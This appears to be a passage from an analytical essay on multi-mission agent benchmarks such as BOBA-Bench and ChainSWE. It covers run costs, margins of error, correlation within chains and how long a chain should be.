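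Some sources don't contain long chains. Jin and colleagues assembled ChainSWE from bugs in six existing benchmarks and found no usable chain longer than five. They discarded the chains of two, which they considered too short to show errors accumulating. That left 97 chains of three, two of four and one of five. They also kept only chains in which another model, Qwen3.7-Max, fixed more than half the bugs when it started from correct earlier fixes. This prevents very hard bugs from dominating the results, but it makes the scores a poor measure of how often agents fix bugs in general.

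Cuadron and Gupta reached chains of 20 changes because they worked through each project's full history instead of relying on bugs that someone else had selected. Even so, only 6,316 of the 14,921 usable changes in their main pool belonged to an unbroken run of 20 or more.

### Paying for the runs

In ChainSWE, Jin and colleagues report average costs from $0.20 per chain with GPT-5.4-nano to $6.80 with GPT-5.5. They ran seven models under three kinds of history and three ways of managing context. Their averages imply a total of about $14,700 for the experiment, which had just 100 chains.

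A chain of 20 missions costs more to run than a shorter one. Cuadron and Gupta estimate that an earlier set of BOBA-Bench runs cost an average of $9 per chain with GLM-5.2 and $22 with GPT-6 Astra. At $22 per chain, one attempt at all 280 chains costs about $6,200, and eight attempts cost about $49,000. The cost of the main runs may be quite different, because the earlier runs kept one conversation per chain and stopped at the first failure. Running the hidden tests costs only about a tenth of a cent per check, excluding the cost of writing them.

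If the conversation carries over between missions, the total amount of text the model reads can grow faster than the chain's length, because the model rereads the conversation at every call. Suppose each mission adds the same amount of text and takes the same number of calls. If the first mission requires one unit of reading, the second requires two, the third three, and so on. A chain of four missions then requires 10 units, and a chain of twenty requires 210. Five chains of four also contain twenty missions but require only 50 units in total.

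Providers charge less for text they have recently processed, which narrows the gap. In ChainSWE, keeping the full conversation still raised the average cost of a chain with Claude Opus 4.5 from $1.50 to $3.10. The other six models had smaller increases.

Time limits can distort the results for long chains. In one test where agents received outside feedback, 18 of Kimi K3's chains reached a 12-hour limit while still passing. Cuadron and Gupta counted them as failures, which put the chain success rate at 56.1%. It would have been 62.5% if all 18 had succeeded.

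### How many chains an average needs

Cuadron and Gupta compare the statistical margin of BOBA-Bench with those of three other benchmarks in which an agent keeps extending the same code. A mission is a development milestone in SWE-Milestone, an upgrade from one release to the next in SWE-Chain, and a checkpoint in SlopCodeBench. The table adds ChainSWE and Tencent's four-mission dialogues, with margins calculated with the same formula.

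| Benchmark | Chains | Missions per chain | Missions in total | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Milestone | 7 | 14.0 | 98 | ±29.8 |
| SWE-Chain | 12 | 12.9 | 155 | ±24.6 |
| SlopCodeBench | 36 | 5.4 | 196 | ±15.5 |
| ChainSWE | 100 | 3.0 | 304 | ±9.6 |
| Multi-Mission Tool Bench | 256 | 4.0 | 1,024 | ±6.1 |
| BOBA-Bench | 280 | 20.0 | 5,600 | ±5.8 |

The paper doesn't give its formula, but the margins match the 95% Wilson interval, a standard interval for a proportion, at a success rate of 50%. At that rate, the margin for n chains is

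margin = 0.98 / √(n + 3.84)

For SWE-Milestone, the 95% margin of error is 0.98/√10.84 = 0.298, or 29.8 points. An agent that scored about 50% on its seven chains could have a true success rate from 20% to 80%. Halving the margin takes roughly four times as many chains.

The formula doesn't include the number of missions per chain. BOBA-Bench has more than five times as many missions as Tencent's dialogues, but nearly the same margin.

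These margins apply only to chain success. A benchmark that reports the share of missions completed, or gives partial credit, usually has a smaller margin than the table shows. In an appendix, Cuadron and Gupta warn that projects, chains and missions aren't interchangeable as statistical units. They also withdraw an earlier argument that the other benchmarks can't distinguish between models.

### Why 5,600 results aren't 5,600 observations

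If all 5,600 results in BOBA-Bench were independent, the margin of error for the share of requests completed would be about 1.3 percentage points. But requests in the same chain share a project, so an early mistake can affect many later results. Some chains also overlap, so there are only 4,404 distinct requests.

Statisticians adjust for such grouping with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

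Here m is the number of results in each chain and r is the correlation between two results from the same chain. Dividing the total number of results by the design effect gives the number of independent results that would be equally informative. If r is 0, that number is 5,600 for BOBA-Bench. If r is 1, every request in a chain has the same outcome, the design effect is 20, and the number falls to 280. Even an r of 0.1 reduces it to about 1,900.

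The published scores give a minimum for r. On its first attempt, GPT-6 Astra completed 75.2% of requests and finished 36.1% of chains without any failure, so it averaged about 61% in the remaining chains. The gap between the flawless chains and the rest is enough on its own to make the variance between chain averages 3.7 times what it would be if requests were independent. r is therefore at least 0.14, and the 5,600 results provide at most as much information as about 1,500 independent ones.

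The 280 chains aren't fully independent either, because they come from 140 projects, with one to five chains from each. When Cuadron and Gupta allow for this, the 95% interval for GPT-6 Astra's first attempt widens from 45.2–56.9% to 44.3–57.8%. The widening across the ten models implies that the 280 chains give about as much precision as 210 chains from separate projects would. A chain from a new project is therefore more useful than another from a project already included, if both take the same effort to build.

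Testing more models doesn't make up for having few chains. When two models both failed somewhere in a chain, they first failed on the same request 45% of the time, compared with 5% expected by chance. On the first attempt, all ten models failed on 44 chains, and all ten completed another 46. Those 90 chains cost as much to run as the others but can't help rank the models on that attempt.

### What repeated attempts add

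Running an existing chain again is easier than writing a new one, and repetition reduces the role of luck. GLM-5.3, for example, completed 46.4% of chains on its first attempt but averaged 51.2% over eight.

But repetition does little for the margin. In Cuadron and Gupta's results, the 95% intervals are 13.2 points wide on average for one attempt per chain and 11.7 for eight. Eight times as many independent chains would have narrowed them to about 4.7 points. For C chains with K attempts each, the variance of the average score is

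variance = B/C + W/(C × K)

where B measures how much chains differ in difficulty and W measures how much an agent varies between attempts at the same chain. More attempts shrink only the part that contains W. The two interval widths imply that B makes up about three quarters of the variance of a single attempt. Even with unlimited attempts, the intervals would be only about 13% narrower than with one.

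Repeated attempts are much better for measuring consistency. The ten models completed 51% of chains on an average attempt, but completed 71% at least once in eight attempts. Agents can therefore complete many chains that they don't complete reliably.

Chain difficulty affects a comparison between two models less when both attempt the same chains. On first attempts, GPT-5.6 completed 45.7% of chains and Claude Opus 4.8 completed 38.2%. Their outcomes differed on only 59 chains, of which GPT-5.6 completed 40 and Claude Opus 4.8 completed 19. The intervals for the two completion rates overlap, but the interval for the difference runs from 2.1 to 13.1 points, so GPT-5.6 is probably better.

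Even a benchmark with many tasks may not rank agents clearly. Cuadron and Gupta cite an analysis by Fengshuo Liu and colleagues (2026) of SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 single missions. Using a paired test, Liu and colleagues found no significant difference between any two adjacent entries in the top thirty.

### The best length if missions are independent

If the only goal is to estimate an agent's accuracy per mission, the best chain length can be calculated under simple assumptions, though none of the benchmark papers does so. Suppose the agent gets each mission right with probability p, independently of the others, and the designer records only whether the whole chain was perfect. Very short chains nearly always succeed and very long ones nearly always fail, so neither gives much information about p.

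The chance of a perfect chain of n missions is s = pⁿ, so the designer can estimate p by taking the nth root of the observed success rate. With C chains, the standard error of that estimate is approximately

SE = (p/n) × √((1 − s)/(s × C))

If the number of chains is fixed, the error is smallest when u = 2(1 − e⁻ᵘ), where u = −ln(s). The solution is u = 1.59, which means that about 20% of chains should succeed. The best length is then

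n = 1.59 / (−ln p)

This gives 4 or 5 missions for an agent with 70% accuracy, 15 at 90%, 31 at 95% and about 159 at 99%. The next table shows the standard error, in percentage points, with 256 chains.

| Missions per chain | Accuracy of 70% | Accuracy of 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 1.9 | 0.7 |
| 10 | 2.6 | 0.5 |
| 20 | almost no perfect chains | 0.4 |
| 31 | almost no perfect chains | 0.4 |

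The answer changes if the designer can run only a fixed number of missions, because longer chains then mean fewer chains. In that case, the standard error is smallest when each mission is run separately. For an agent with 70% accuracy, the standard error is 1.4 points with 1,024 single missions and 1.9 points with 256 chains of four. At 95% accuracy, the standard error with chains of twenty is 1.3 times as large as with the same number of missions run separately.

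A designer loses precision by scoring each chain only as a pass or fail. If missions are independent, scoring each one avoids this loss, because how they are grouped doesn't matter. But independence would also make chains unnecessary, since a designer could measure the success rate p on single missions and calculate the success rate for a chain of n missions as pⁿ.

### What only a long chain can show

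Long chains are useful because missions affect one another. In BOBA-Bench, when an agent's first failure broke its own earlier work, 35% of the time it broke work from at least five requests earlier. This can only happen in a chain of at least six missions, so Tencent's dialogues and the chains in ChainSWE are too short to show it.

However, the number of missions in a chain can overstate how many build on one another in sequence. Cuadron and Gupta traced which of the developers' changes used a function, class or module that an earlier change had introduced. In the median chain, the longest series of such links was 6, out of a possible 19. If a designer mainly wants to study dependence, a shorter chain of closely linked missions may work as well. Jin and colleagues took roughly this approach by accepting only bugs whose fixes overlap.

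A long chain contains shorter ones, so an evaluator who scores every mission gets a result for each shorter length from the same run. The following table shows, for two models, the percentage of BOBA-Bench chains with no mistake up to a given request.

| Requests so far | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90.7 | 73.6 | 17.1 |
| 10 | 75.4 | 52.5 | 22.9 |
| 15 | 66.4 | 40.7 | 25.7 |
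| 20 | 55.7 | 27.5 | 28.2 |

The gap between the models widens with chain length, but so does the uncertainty. If the chains are treated as independent samples, the gap is 5.4 times its standard error after five requests and 7.1 times after twenty. Cuadron and Gupta could have used the same 5,600 requests to make four times as many chains, each with five requests, and a gap of 17.1 points would then have been 10.8 times its standard error. Shorter chains would therefore have ranked these two models more reliably with the same number of requests, though chains of twenty show much more about how their mistakes spread.

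### Cheaper ways to test long chains

A program can generate a chain of any length. For example, nobody had to write missions or check reference answers for Sinha and colleagues' running-total task, but it is very different from an agent's usual work.

Partial credit makes each chain more informative. When about half of chains succeed, pass-or-fail scores have a standard deviation of 50 points. If partial scores had a standard deviation of 25 points, a quarter as many chains would give the same margin of error.

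But partial credit measures how far an agent got, which can change the ranking. Yu and colleagues also report a progress score for missions whose tools depend on one another. DeepSeek-V3 completed about 14% of these missions and Doubao-1.5-pro about 8%, yet Doubao-1.5-pro had the higher progress score (30.2% compared with 27.5%). There are only about 100 such missions, so these differences may be noise. Partial progress is also of little use to someone who needs a finished result.

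Some designers use a few very large chains. The written requirements in SWE-Milestone average 18,900 words per chain, or about 1,350 per milestone, which is more than twice the average for a BOBA-Bench request. Missions this large can show in detail how an agent handles a big project. But SWE-Milestone has only seven chains, so even a large difference in chain success could be due to chance.

Establishing high reliability takes many tasks, whatever their length. METR estimates that measuring a 99% time horizon would take about 300 diverse tasks in each band of task length. This is consistent with the fact that an agent that fails 1% of tasks has about a 5% chance of completing 300 without a failure. With fewer tasks, even a perfect score wouldn't rule out a 1% failure rate at the usual 95% confidence level.

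### Was four missions enough?

The argument that falling accuracy made longer chains unnecessary is reasonable if the score is chain success, because almost all longer chains would have failed. The 16 main models in WildToolBench completed all four missions in 9.7% of dialogues on average, or about 25 out of 256. If accuracy had stayed near 42% on further missions, they would have completed all five missions in about 10 dialogues and all eight in fewer than one. The models' average accuracy over the four positions was 53%, and the best length at that accuracy is between two and three missions.

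The argument is much weaker for position accuracy, because earlier failures don't lower the score when the model is given a correct history. The better models still completed 35 to 50% of fourth missions. A fifth mission in each of the 256 dialogues would have had a margin of error of about six points, the same as the fourth. The results also don't show whether accuracy levels off near 40% or keeps dropping.

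A modest extension could have helped show whether accuracy keeps falling after the fourth mission or levels off. Average accuracy fell by about 5 points between the third and fourth missions. If it kept falling at that rate, it would be about 37% on the fifth mission and 21% on the eighth. If it levelled off, it would be 42% on both. With 256 extra missions, the team could have added either one mission to every dialogue or four missions to 64 of them. For a typical model, the two predictions would differ by about 1.7 standard errors under the first design and 3.4 under the second, so the longer chains would have been the better test.

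This plan would have sacrificed complete coverage, a central aim of the benchmark. Eight missions allow 65,536 possible sequences of mission types, and 64 dialogues could cover only a tiny fraction of them. Yu and colleagues also relied on just five experts to correct the model's drafts. Given these constraints, stopping at four missions was defensible.

They also argue that agents' poor performance reduces the need for a larger test set. Low scores do leave room for better models to stand out, and the four-mission dialogues were enough to show an average fall of 27 points. But poor performance doesn't make a small test more precise, because the standard error of a score near 40% is almost as large as it would be at 50%, where it peaks.

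Chains of four requests are too short for today's coding agents. In BOBA-Bench, 74 to 91% of chains, depending on the model, were still free of mistakes after five requests. For a fixed number of chains and the failure rates that Cuadron and Gupta measured, the formula gives a best length of about 26 requests for Claude Opus 4.8 and 56 for Claude Opus 5.5.
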